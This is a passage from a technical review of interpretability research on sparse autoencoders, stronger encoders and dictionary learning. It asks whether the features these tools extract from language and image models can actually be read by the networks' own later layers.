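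The width of the range also depends on the simplifications. The solver's figure assumes that the activation contains only the listed features. The Lasso, a version of ℓ1 minimisation that allows for noise, needs about 2k log(m − k) dimensions to find the active features, or roughly 2,800 here. But giving all active features the same strength helps the threshold layer. If one feature had strength 0.3 and the rest had strength 1, its average reading in 4,096 dimensions would be less than two standard deviations above that of an absent feature. A cut-off of 0.72 would nearly always miss it, whereas a solver can subtract the strong features and examine what remains.

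Li and colleagues' lower limit applies to units whose weights depend only on their own feature's direction, but training could also adapt a unit's weights to the other directions. The comparison also gives the solver the correct dictionary, which an extractor has to learn.

### Reading fewer features, or using more layers

The calculation requires a layer to read all million features, but a real layer has too few neurons for that. If it reads 1,000 of them, again in 4,096 dimensions, it raises only about 0.7 false alarms per input on average, even with a cut-off of 0.5.

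A neuron that reads one feature gives a false alarm on about one input in 1,450, but the feature is present on only one input in 10,000, so roughly seven in every eight of the neuron's activations are mistakes. With a cut-off of 0.72, only about one in fifty activations is a mistake, but the neuron misses about 4% of the true cases. So in this example a neuron can read any particular feature quite well, but a layer cannot read all of them at once without error.

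The lower bounds show that if a network packs its features densely enough, a layer will read some feature incorrectly on some input. They don't show that any particular feature is inaccessible. Training could also arrange the directions so that the features a later layer needs suffer less interference and the errors fall on features that matter little. Showing that a particular extracted feature is inaccessible therefore requires examining that feature and the layers after it.

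A network can read more with extra layers, since a few rounds of ISTA already improve on a single threshold. Garg and colleagues leave open how many features a two-layer decoder could handle. Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Renpu Liu and colleagues that transformers, the type of network used for language models, can implement algorithms like learned ISTA. But the proof concerns sparse recovery problems given to the network in its input, and doesn't establish that a language model decodes its own activations this way. Vompa says the connection between these limits and how language models work is speculative.

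### Computing with features in superposition

A network must also compute with the features it reads, which can be harder than reading them. The simplest case is a logical AND, which detects whether two features are both present. If each feature is either 0 or 1, one neuron can do this by computing ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, so a separate neuron for each pair is infeasible.

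In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show how to compute all the pairs with far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both "French" and "question" shows whether both features are present. Some of these neurons will respond too strongly because their subset contains a third active feature, but this is rare when few features are active, and averaging reduces the effect.

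The construction also works when the input features are themselves in superposition. The paper's abstract gives the number of neurons as about m^(2/3), and one of its theorems gives about √m, both ignoring powers of log m. Those powers can be large. Even for inputs without superposition, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to log⁸ m, and log⁸ m is about 1.3 billion when m is a million. The result describes how the number of neurons grows for very large m, but it is little help in judging what a layer of 4,096 neurons can compute.

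Hänni and colleagues also explain why a feature must be readable with a small error before the network can compute with it. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, even if only slightly. Two features can both be linearly separable even though no weighted sum detects their AND, before or after another layer of neurons. If each feature has a weighted sum that is close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent, a layer can read both features and make their AND available to the next layer. A probe that classifies texts correctly may therefore have found a feature that the network cannot easily combine with others.

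Small errors can grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers between the layers that compute. An error-correction layer outputs the same features it receives, with less interference. With d neurons, it can do this for about d^1.5 features, again ignoring powers of logarithms, on nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs. So, at least in theory, a layer can reduce interference among many more features than it has neurons, which bears on the objection that ISTA needs one neuron for every feature.

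There is weak evidence of error correction in a real model. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has plateaus around its activations where small changes hardly affect the output. Error correction would produce such plateaus, but other mechanisms might too.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that any network that computes m′ output features in superposition needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. The two bounds are consistent, since a layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. For a million output features, the bound on neurons is about 3,700, ignoring constants. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, because the number of features that d dimensions can hold grows exponentially with d. A network could therefore carry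 many more features in its activations than any one layer could compute.

In the running example, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 20,600 dimensions for a layer that reads every pairwise AND directly with one threshold each, three times the 6,900 for reading the features themselves. Computing the ANDs takes more dimensions because each threshold has to work despite interference in two readings at once. A pair with both features present must score higher than a pair with only one present, even when interference makes both readings unusually low in the first pair and unusually high in the second.

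It is unclear whether training leads networks to constructions like these. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied small networks that learned the all-pairs AND task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' main construction. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, dispute that a related toy model computes in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it probably does when the training loss uses the fourth power of the error, which penalises occasional large errors much more heavily than the usual square. If both 2026 papers are right, what a network learns to compute in superposition depends on how training penalises its errors.

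Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs of its sparse inputs available to linear probes. They suggest that this could explain interpretability researcher Samuel Marks's observation that probes can read arbitrary XORs (exactly one of two features is present) from language models. Each of these combinations is an accessible feature of a random layer, even though the layer hasn't learned to detect it and even if no later layer responds to it.

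## Stronger encoders: what they recover and what that shows

In theory, some activations have a code that a solver can find exactly but a single layer of neurons cannot. Several groups have tried stronger encoders on artificial data, image models and the language model GPT-2, and most got better codes than an SAE's encoder produces. Whether a network could read those codes too depends partly on how the stronger encoder works.

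### Ways to compute a better code

ISTA corrects the whole code in every round, but it may need many rounds. In 2009 Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published a faster version, FISTA, which adds momentum by starting each correction slightly beyond the current code, in the direction the code last moved. After t rounds, ISTA's loss is guaranteed to be within a constant times 1/t of the minimum, and FISTA's within a constant times 1/t². If these guarantees reflect actual performance, FISTA needs about 100 rounds to get as close to the minimum as ISTA does in 10,000.

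Matching pursuit builds the code one feature at a time. It takes the dot product of the activation with every direction in the dictionary, picks the feature with the largest dot product, and uses that value as the feature's strength. Then it subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and repeats these steps on the remainder (the residual).

When A and B are both present in the example of three arrows at 120 degrees, the activation's dot products with A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B tie. If matching pursuit picks A, it gives A a strength of 0.5, and the residual has a dot product of 0.75 with B. After two steps the code is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, when both should be 1. Further steps would bring it closer. After each step, orthogonal matching pursuit refits the strengths of all the features picked so far, and it gets both strengths right in two steps. But the exact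 refit runs slowly on the chips that run language models, so Smith used gradient pursuit, which replaces the refit with a single step that reduces the reconstruction error.

These methods resemble a network less than ISTA does. Like a Top-k encoder, a pursuit has to compare thousands of features with one another, but it does this at every step. It also needs about one step for each active feature, so 40 active features take about 40 steps in sequence, whereas GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

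An MLP encoder is a more modest change. It puts a layer of ordinary neurons between the activation and the code, and keeps the SAE's linear decoder. It still works in one pass and doesn't search for anything. For the three arrows, this is already enough. The strength of A is

ReLU(x·A + |x·B − x·C|/3)

and a hidden layer can supply the absolute value, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). When A and B are both present, the formula gives 0.5 + 1.5/3 = 1 for A. When only A is present, the matching formula for B gives −0.5 + 1.5/3 = 0. It is exact for any one or two features at any positive strengths. So two layers of neurons in a row can read exactly what no single layer can.

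### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder, which applies one linear map followed by a ReLU, must get some codes wrong when there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be active together, and compressed sensing allows exact recovery.

They illustrate the theorem with three features in two dimensions and at most two active, the case of the three arrows. Suppose the encoder's unit for A computes w·x + b before its ReLU. It must output 1 both when A is active alone and when A and B are active together, so w·B = 0. Likewise, w·C = 0. The three arrows sum to zero, so A = −B − C, and w·A = 0 as well. The unit then computes b for every input, so it cannot output 1 for A and 0 for B.

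The general proof, which leaves out the bias, uses the same idea. Consider a table whose rows are the inputs with one active feature and whose columns are the encoder's units. The two-feature inputs force every entry off the diagonal to be zero, so with N features the table has rank N. But the activation has only M dimensions, so the table's rank can be at most M, which is smaller. (In the case of the arrows, the correct code is unique only because strengths cannot be negative. Otherwise C at a strength of −1 would explain the same activation as A and B together, with one feature fewer.)

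The theorem requires perfect recovery of every possible code and shows only that the amortisation gap isn't zero. It would apply to a million features in 999,999 dimensions, where the gap might be too small to notice. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder finds the right active features with high probability if the codes are typical and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The results are compatible because the earlier proofs don't guarantee success on every code.

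It also supports both sides of the argument about access. Each unit of the encoder computes what a neuron computes, so the theorem applies equally to a layer of the network. If only one layer reads the activation, there must be codes that a solver could recover and the network could not, which is what Bricken and colleagues were worried about. If a layer reads A and B at half their true strength and the network acts on those readings, an SAE that also reads them at half strength gets the code wrong but correctly describes what the network reads.

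### Recovery on artificial data

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues made data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active on each input. They scored each method by pairing its features with the true ones and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

They tested the encoder separately by supplying either the true codes or the true dictionary. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP encoder with 1,024 hidden neurons scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE's encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and a search that started from the one-pass encoder's codes scored highest.

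In the realistic case, where each method has to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than every other method. Sparse coding searches for the codes during training as well as afterwards. Adding a search to a finished SAE made little difference, presumably because the SAE's dictionary was by then the limiting factor. Sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly every combination of sizes tested, and by more where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. Its advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in real text.

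These results are good evidence that a one-pass encoder misses recoverable information, at least on small problems. (In the realistic case, each method trained on only 1,024 inputs.) The results don't show whether a network could access that information, because the experiment has no network. The features that count as true are the ones O'Neill and colleagues used to generate the data.

### Explanation scores on GPT-2

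The same team also trained three extractors on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Each had a dictionary of 16,896 features and trained on 406 million tokens of web text. One was an ordinary SAE, one had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden neurons, and one used an iterative method, the locally competitive algorithm, with 100 search steps per batch.

They then picked 500 features at random from each extractor. For each feature, one copy of GPT-4o received the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the next tokens it made more or less likely, and wrote a short explanation. A second copy used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score of these predictions, which falls with both false alarms and misses, served as the feature's explanation score.

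| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Features that never activate | Median explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | 19 | none | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |

The MLP encoder did better than the SAE on reconstruction, sparsity and explanation at once. One of its features responds to "to" before a verb of purpose, and another responds to "than" in comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable features do not require a simple encoder.

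This seems right for the MLP encoder, with some reservations. O'Neill and colleagues don't know why its features scored so much higher, and say this needs investigation. They report a test statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the three groups, but that test cannot give more than 1,499 for 1,500 scores, so either the test covered additional data or there is a mistake. The explanations also used only each feature's strongest activations, although the encoders may differ most on weak ones. Explanation scores can be high even for features from an untrained network.

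We can conclude much less from the result for the iterative method. O'Neill and colleagues hadn't optimised it for an experiment of this size, and they attributed its lower score to poor training. The comparison also wasn't at equal sparsity, because the iterative codes had about half as many active features as the SAE's after tiny values were set to zero. So it is still unclear how interpretable the features of a well-tuned iterative extractor would be, and the original worry was about extractors of that kind.

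### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

Smith kept the dictionary that an SAE had learned but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a search run on each activation. He calls this inference-time optimisation. His main aim was to compare dictionaries without the quality of their encoders affecting the results.

He measured success by loss recovered. To calculate it, one replaces the activation with the extractor's reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and checks how much worse it predicts the next token. The scale runs from 0%, when the activation is set to zero, to 100%, when the network does as well as before. In one of Conmy and Nanda's experiments, the reconstruction raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeroing the activation raised it above 10, so the SAE recovered around 97.5%.

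On a single-layer model, the search generally recovered significantly more loss than the encoder at the same L0. The dictionary still mattered, since the search did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size. Smith saw similar results in larger models.

More surprisingly, the best dictionary came from an SAE trained with about 99 active features per activation. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the search could use only 20 features. Smith found much the same when he kept the original encoder and dropped all but its strongest features. He suggests training SAEs to be less sparse than one would want for interpretation, then making the codes sparser.

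Smith also inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable they were. But the search and the encoder often chose different features for the same activation. For one feature he examined closely, the two methods gave similar strengths when the feature was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated. He didn't know whether the weak activations were mostly noise or whether the two methods detect weak features differently. He advised against replacing SAE encoders with the search until someone had studied its interpretability in more detail.

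Smith thought the worry about access applied much less to this use of a search, because an SAE had learned the dictionary. But that reason applies more to the directions than to the codes, since the search may report a feature on inputs where neither the encoder nor any layer of the network would detect it. This is most likely to happen with the weak activations on which the two methods disagree.

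The increase in loss recovered also doesn't show whether the network could compute or use the features. A more accurate reconstruction of the activation will help the network predict, whatever features the search uses. Even the raw neurons, used as a dictionary, would recover all of the loss.

### Matching pursuit during training

Smith ran the search after training, so it did not affect the dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built matching pursuit into the SAE itself. Their MP-SAE uses a fixed or variable number of pursuit steps as its encoder, and training adjusts the dictionary to suit them. The MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights because each step takes dot products with the dictionary's directions.

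The pursuit encoder is designed to find features that are "nonlinearly accessible", meaning that no single linear map can read them from the activation. Each step of the pursuit is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on which features the earlier steps picked, so the full code is not linear in the activation. "Accessible" here means that this procedure can find the feature, whether or not the network can.

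The test on artificial data used a hierarchy of 20 features, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three of the parents having three children each. A child could be active only if its parent was, as "poodle" implies "dog". An ordinary SAE tended to merge each child's direction with its parent's and then underestimate the parent whenever a child was active, a problem known as feature absorption. MP-SAE recovered the hierarchy perfectly when features at the same level were uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the hierarchy only partly, and at 0.9 it activated just one child per parent and failed to capture the correlations.

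The comparison is weaker evidence about encoders than it looks, because the experiment changed the training objective as well as the encoder. In the uncorrelated version, all 20 directions are at right angles in a 20-dimensional space, so a one-pass encoder could read every feature exactly by taking dot products. Something in training must have led the SAE away from that solution, likely the sparsity penalty. If a parent and its child both have strength 1.5, listing them separately adds 3 units of penalty, whereas one merged feature adds about 2.1. MP-SAE had no such penalty and added features until the residual was small or the set of active features stopped changing.

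*From Flat to Hierarchical* also compares extractors on activations from the final layers of four image models. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other designs at similar sparsity. One of the models, CLIP, places images and captions in the same space. In CLIP, ordinary SAEs mostly found features that responded only to images or only to captions, while MP-SAE found many that responded to both.

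A final layer is a poor place to look for nonlinearly accessible features, because little or nothing of the network remains after it to use them. There is better reason to think CLIP uses its shared features, since it matches images with captions by taking dot products, which depend on what the image and caption representations have in common. But nobody tested this by removing a shared feature and checking whether the matches changed.

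A companion study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly how the encoder affects the dictionary by testing the designs on images of handwritten digits. One-pass inference is only guaranteed to work when directions overlap very little, and the one-pass SAEs did learn directions closer to right angles than MP-SAE's. MP-SAE learned a dictionary full of similar directions but picked dissimilar ones for any given image. With 10 active features, it kept improving as its dictionary grew, while the one-pass designs levelled off.

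If a language model represents related concepts with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues' results suggest, a one-pass SAE may have trouble learning those directions accurately. The weak encoder would cause this problem even for features that the network can read well.

### Which features an encoder can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, treat this kind of bias as a general property of encoders. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the region of activation space in which a feature is active is always a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such an encoder can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. A Top-k encoder has more flexible regions, which depend on the angle of the activation, but it gives every input the same number of active features, so it has trouble when some concepts vary in many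 more dimensions than others.

They tested both limits with artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In the first test, in two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin and others closer in, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs isolated an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. The second test used five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A Top-k SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

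Hindupur and colleagues also built an encoder, SpaDE, which measures the activation's distance from a set of learned points and makes the features compete. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE had features that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On the image model DINOv2, its features matched the image classes best. However, the concepts in each test were mutually exclusive, which suits an encoder based on distance, whereas the features of real text usually occur in combination.

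One could reply that a half-space is the right shape, because a neuron is also active on a half-space. If a single layer reads the activation, an encoder limited to half-spaces has the same bias as the network. A Top-k encoder has a different bias, which no layer of neurons shares.

This reply fails when more layers remain. One neuron can respond to everything beyond one line, and another to everything beyond a second line further out. A neuron in the next layer can then subtract one response from the other and respond only to the strip in between. With a few more neurons, it can respond to a closed region such as an inner cluster. So restricting the encoder to a ReLU layer guards against features the network cannot read, but may also leave out features it can read in two steps.

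The experiments don't show that the missing concepts are features of the network, though. An F1 score measures how well a feature matches a label that people chose. A network trained on a grammar probably needs to track parts of speech, but it might do so without computing any one number that is positive for nouns and zero for everything else.

### From interpretable to accessible

O'Neill and colleagues offer their results as an answer to Bricken and colleagues. The results do answer the charge that stronger encoders produce unnatural features that nobody can interpret. But the worry in 2023 was about whether the network itself could access the features, and people can easily understand a feature that the network cannot read. In the example of the railway conductor, "this ticket came from the machine on platform 2" clearly explains what the barcode encodes, even though the conductor can't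 read the barcode.

They also argue that one-pass encoders are too restrictive because a transformer produces its activations through many rounds of attention and MLP computation. But those rounds come before the activation, and what the network can access in it depends on the layers after it. In their experiment, only three or four of GPT-2 small's twelve layers come after the activations they studied. An MLP encoder has two nonlinear steps, which is within that depth, although its hidden layer is almost three times as wide as one of GPT-2's. A search with 100 steps far exceeds that depth, unless the network has learned a shortcut like the one learned ISTA uses. Their best result comes from an encoder that the later layers could plausibly match, so it is a good argument for allowing two steps instead of one, but a much weaker argument for allowing any number.

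Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an extractor should find. In a later paper, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues describe the goal as recovering the variables in the world that produced the data, such as whether an image contains an elephant. They assume that these variables are easier to interpret than any mixture of them, so they can use interpretability as a stand-in for correctness. Under that definition, a better solver makes an extractor more accurate, regardless of what the network can read. They also suggest that poor inference could explain why the features extracted from different models don't always agree. But Bricken and colleagues wanted to know how the network works, and for that purpose the variables matter only if the network can access them.

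Researchers could test whether a network can access a feature by training a small network on inputs where a strong encoder and a one-pass encoder disagree about that feature. The small network would predict the strong encoder's output from the activation at a given layer, using no more layers or neurons than the real network has after that layer. If it succeeded on new inputs, the feature would be accessible. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the small network might have trained badly.

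Testing whether the network uses the feature would be more direct, and a positive result would also show that the network can access it. One could remove the feature on inputs where only the strong encoder marks it as active, run the rest of the network, and measure how its predictions change. If the network uses the feature on those inputs, the change should resemble the effect of removing it where both encoders mark it as active, and differ from the effect of removing an unrelated direction of the same length. A change in the output would not be enough evidence by itself, because a large enough change in almost any direction will cause one.

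None of these studies made either measurement. O'Neill and colleagues scored explanations without intervening on GPT-2, and the work on MP-SAE and SpaDE relied on reconstruction, geometry and labels. Smith came closest by running the network on his reconstructions, but he replaced the whole activation at once and did not isolate the features that only the search had found.

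## Learning the dictionary with stronger algorithms

Most of the evidence on stronger encoders is about computing a code. But Bricken and colleagues were worried about iterative dictionary learning, in which a strong method chooses the directions as well as the code, and Smith also thought most of the danger came from this. Two groups have since tried it on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters.

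### K-SVD

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD in 2006. It starts with random directions and alternates between two steps:

1. **Sparse encoding.** Hold the dictionary fixed and find a code with at most k active features for each activation, for example by matching pursuit.
2. **Dictionary update.** Go through the directions one at a time. For each, take the activations whose codes use it and subtract what the other features contribute. Then replace the direction with the one that best fits all the remainders, and adjust the strengths to match.

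If the codes and the other directions are already right, the remainders all point the same way, and a single update finds the true direction. K-SVD finds the best-fitting direction with a singular value decomposition, which gives the method its name. Stanford AI Lab compares K-SVD to k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. K-SVD differs in assigning each point to several clusters at once.

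The original algorithm is slow because every update depends on the one before it and requires decomposing a large matrix. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, made four changes:

- They store the dot products between directions in advance, so each step of the pursuit needs only a lookup and an addition.
- They update a batch of directions at once, one for each processor thread, and share the results before starting the next batch. This isn't equivalent to the original algorithm, but they found that it hardly slows convergence.
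- They compute only the first singular vector, using a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of activations.
- They use a different batch of activations in each round.

With these changes, learning 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations took about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate from smaller runs that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days.

This weakens but doesn't remove Bricken and colleagues' other reason for using SAEs, which was that classical methods couldn't handle enough data. Valentin and colleagues used 2.6 million activations, while Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 3,000 times as many. Valentin and colleagues stopped there because reconstruction had stopped improving, but a dictionary can keep changing long after that. They also cite a theoretical result that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the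 square of the dictionary's size. By that rule, their larger dictionary of 16,384 directions needed 16 times as much data as the smaller one, but they used the same amount for both.

### What similar scores show

Valentin and colleagues tested their dictionaries on six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. Two are loss recovered and an automated explanation score. The other four assess feature absorption, whether a few features can identify a given concept (sparse probing), whether changing selected features removes a spurious correlation, and whether changing selected features alters one attribute without affecting others.

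Stanford AI Lab's summary calls DB-KSVD competitive on all six metrics, but the paper makes an exception for explanation scores. With 4,096 directions, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on everything except explanations and one of the sparse probing results, and it roughly matched newer SAEs on everything except explanations.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may have scored alike because both are close to the best possible result. Alternatively, the benchmark may not distinguish well between good dictionaries. Either way, the scores are little help in judging whether K-SVD is "too strong". An accurate reconstruction scores well on loss recovered whatever features produce it. Several of the other tests first select the features most relevant to a chosen concept, so a dictionary could score just as well even if it contained many features that no layer can read.

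It would be more informative to match the directions in the two dictionaries and examine those that only K-SVD found. Valentin and colleagues instead measured how much the directions within each dictionary overlap. Their 4,096-direction dictionaries contained many near-duplicates, especially when few features could be active. Near-duplicates make it hard for any method to tell which feature is present. If μ is the largest dot product between two different directions, a classical result guarantees that a search finds the right code when

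k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

When a dictionary contains near-duplicates, μ is close to 1 and the guarantee covers almost nothing. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and even if 4,096 directions were spread as far apart as possible in that space, the guarantee would cover at most 36 active features. Valentin and colleagues therefore tried a Matryoshka version, which learns the dictionary in groups and fits each group to what the earlier ones left unexplained. It had fewer near-duplicates and, at this size, better explanation scores.

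They also compared K-SVD's dictionary with the SAE's on the image model DINOv2, computing the codes for both by matching pursuit so that only the dictionaries differed. In the larger version of the model, with 32 active features, K-SVD's dictionary reconstructed the activations better, explaining 82% of the variance compared with 79% for the SAE's. But it was worse at isolating human categories. The best single feature for each image class identified that class with 89% accuracy for K-SVD and 93% for the SAE.

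About half of the strengths in K-SVD's codes for these images were negative, compared with about 5% for the SAE's dictionary. A ReLU neuron responds to only one side of a direction, so a network would need two neurons to detect a feature that takes both signs. K-SVD's features are therefore a worse match for what neurons detect, but this mismatch comes from allowing negative strengths, not from the stronger search.

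### New combinations of known concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extractors can recognise familiar concepts in combinations missing from the training data. The three arrows at 120 degrees show why this is difficult. Suppose each feature has a strength between 0 and 1 when present, and a linear probe must detect whether A's strength is above 0.5. In training, A and C each appear only with B.

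A weighted sum that gives 1 for A and 0 for B classifies every training example correctly. But the three arrows add up to zero, so the same sum must give −1 for C. When A appears with C for the first time, the sum subtracts C's strength from A's, and the probe detects A only if the difference is more than 0.5. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A search for the sparsest code would still get every case right.

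Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with 10 active on each input. The concept of interest appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the other half in the test. They scored recovery as O'Neill and colleagues did, with 1 as a perfect score. They searched with FISTA, and their classical dictionary learning alternated FISTA with updates to the dictionary, much like the two steps of K-SVD.

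| Dictionary | Method for computing codes | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | Search | At least 0.95 |
| Learned by the classical method | Search | About 0.75 to 0.95 on smaller problems |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE's encoder | Mostly about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | Search | Mostly about 0.15 to 0.4 |

The paper's conclusion gives the first score as at least 0.83, but even a score of 0.83 would show that a search can solve the problem with the right dictionary. Since replacing the SAE's encoder made little difference, Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE's dictionary is the main obstacle. This agrees with what O'Neill and colleagues found when they added a search to a finished SAE.

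The appendix complicates this conclusion. One part reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder. With 5,000 concepts and a better-chosen penalty, the search raised some scores from about 0.25 to 0.4. Top-K SAEs were a clear exception. With 100 concepts, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and their recovery score was about 0.87. According to the text, this advantage disappears with thousands of concepts, but a figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

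The other SAEs may have been badly tuned. When 10 of the 100 concepts were active, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their features on each input. Training puts little pressure on an SAE to learn the right directions if its codes aren't sparse. Top-K SAEs can't fail in this way, which may be why they did so much better. So the experiment is better evidence against these SAEs than against SAEs in general.

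Classical dictionary learning did well on problems with up to 500 concepts (1,000 according to the paper's conclusion), where a classifier using its codes was right on 92% of the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The method's recovery score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues call for dictionary learning algorithms that scale better.

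But the training set had 5,000 inputs at every size, so each concept was active on about 100 inputs when there were 500 concepts and on only about five when there were 10,000. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, increasing the appearances per concept from about 10 to about 100 raised the recovery score from 0.5 to 0.98. A lack of data therefore probably explains at least part of the decline at larger sizes.

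In the three-concept case, they also added a layer of 256 neurons to an SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly, but misidentified the new combination as familiar ones. Two layers of neurons can read every pair of the three arrows, as the formula for an MLP encoder shows, but training doesn't necessarily make them do so for pairs missing from the training data.

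Like O'Neill and colleagues' scores on artificial data, these compare an extractor with the concepts that generated the data, not with anything a network reads. If anything, they give some support to the worry about strong extractors. A network trained without examples of A and C together might make the same mistake as the linear probe and act as if A were absent. A search that reported A would then be right about the data but wrong about what the network had read, which is what someone would need to know to explain the network's mistake.

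Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features and eight text classification tasks. Classifiers averaged 95.79% accuracy with the classical method's codes, 94.63% with a Top-K SAE's and 95.62% with the raw activations. The classical method beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. This shows that it works at a realistic size and that its codes keep more of the relevant information than this SAE's. But its advantage over raw activations is less than 0.2 percentage points, and no combinations of concepts were missing from training. Accurate classification also doesn't show that Gemma uses any of the features.

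### Different dictionaries from the same data

A better algorithm can find the right dictionary only if there is one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their initial weights.

They paired the features to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none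 of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity well. So a feature that people can easily interpret may still be missing from another SAE trained on the same data.

Overlap depends on the SAE's design and training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than Top-K SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% overlap. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the network uses.

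The network is the same in every run, so the differences must come from the extractor. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima where training can settle. This casts doubt on the hope that a weak encoder is enough to find the network's own features, since these dictionaries disagreed even though one-pass encoders detected all of their features. A feature found by only one SAE may well be accessible, but nothing about the encoder shows which dictionary is closer to how the network works.

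In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the disagreement matters less than one would expect from the percentages. Stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. Together, though, the unstable features span low-dimensional subspaces that reappear from run to run, so they aren't just noise. For example, if something varies within a plane, two SAEs may describe it with different pairs of directions in that plane. Both have found the right plane, and there may be no fact about which pair is correct.

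### When a dictionary is unique

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) gives conditions under which there is one right dictionary. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K out of M "atomic" directions, the directions are spread out enough for the codes to be unique, and every set of K atoms occurs together at sufficiently varied strengths. Then, to describe every activation exactly, any other dictionary with M directions needs more than K active features on some input, and a dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K.

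Merging atoms doesn't help. For example, a dictionary could replace "salt" and "pepper" with one entry for "salt and pepper". This saves space and works well for most recipes, but to describe a recipe with salt alone, the dictionary needs another entry that cancels the pepper.

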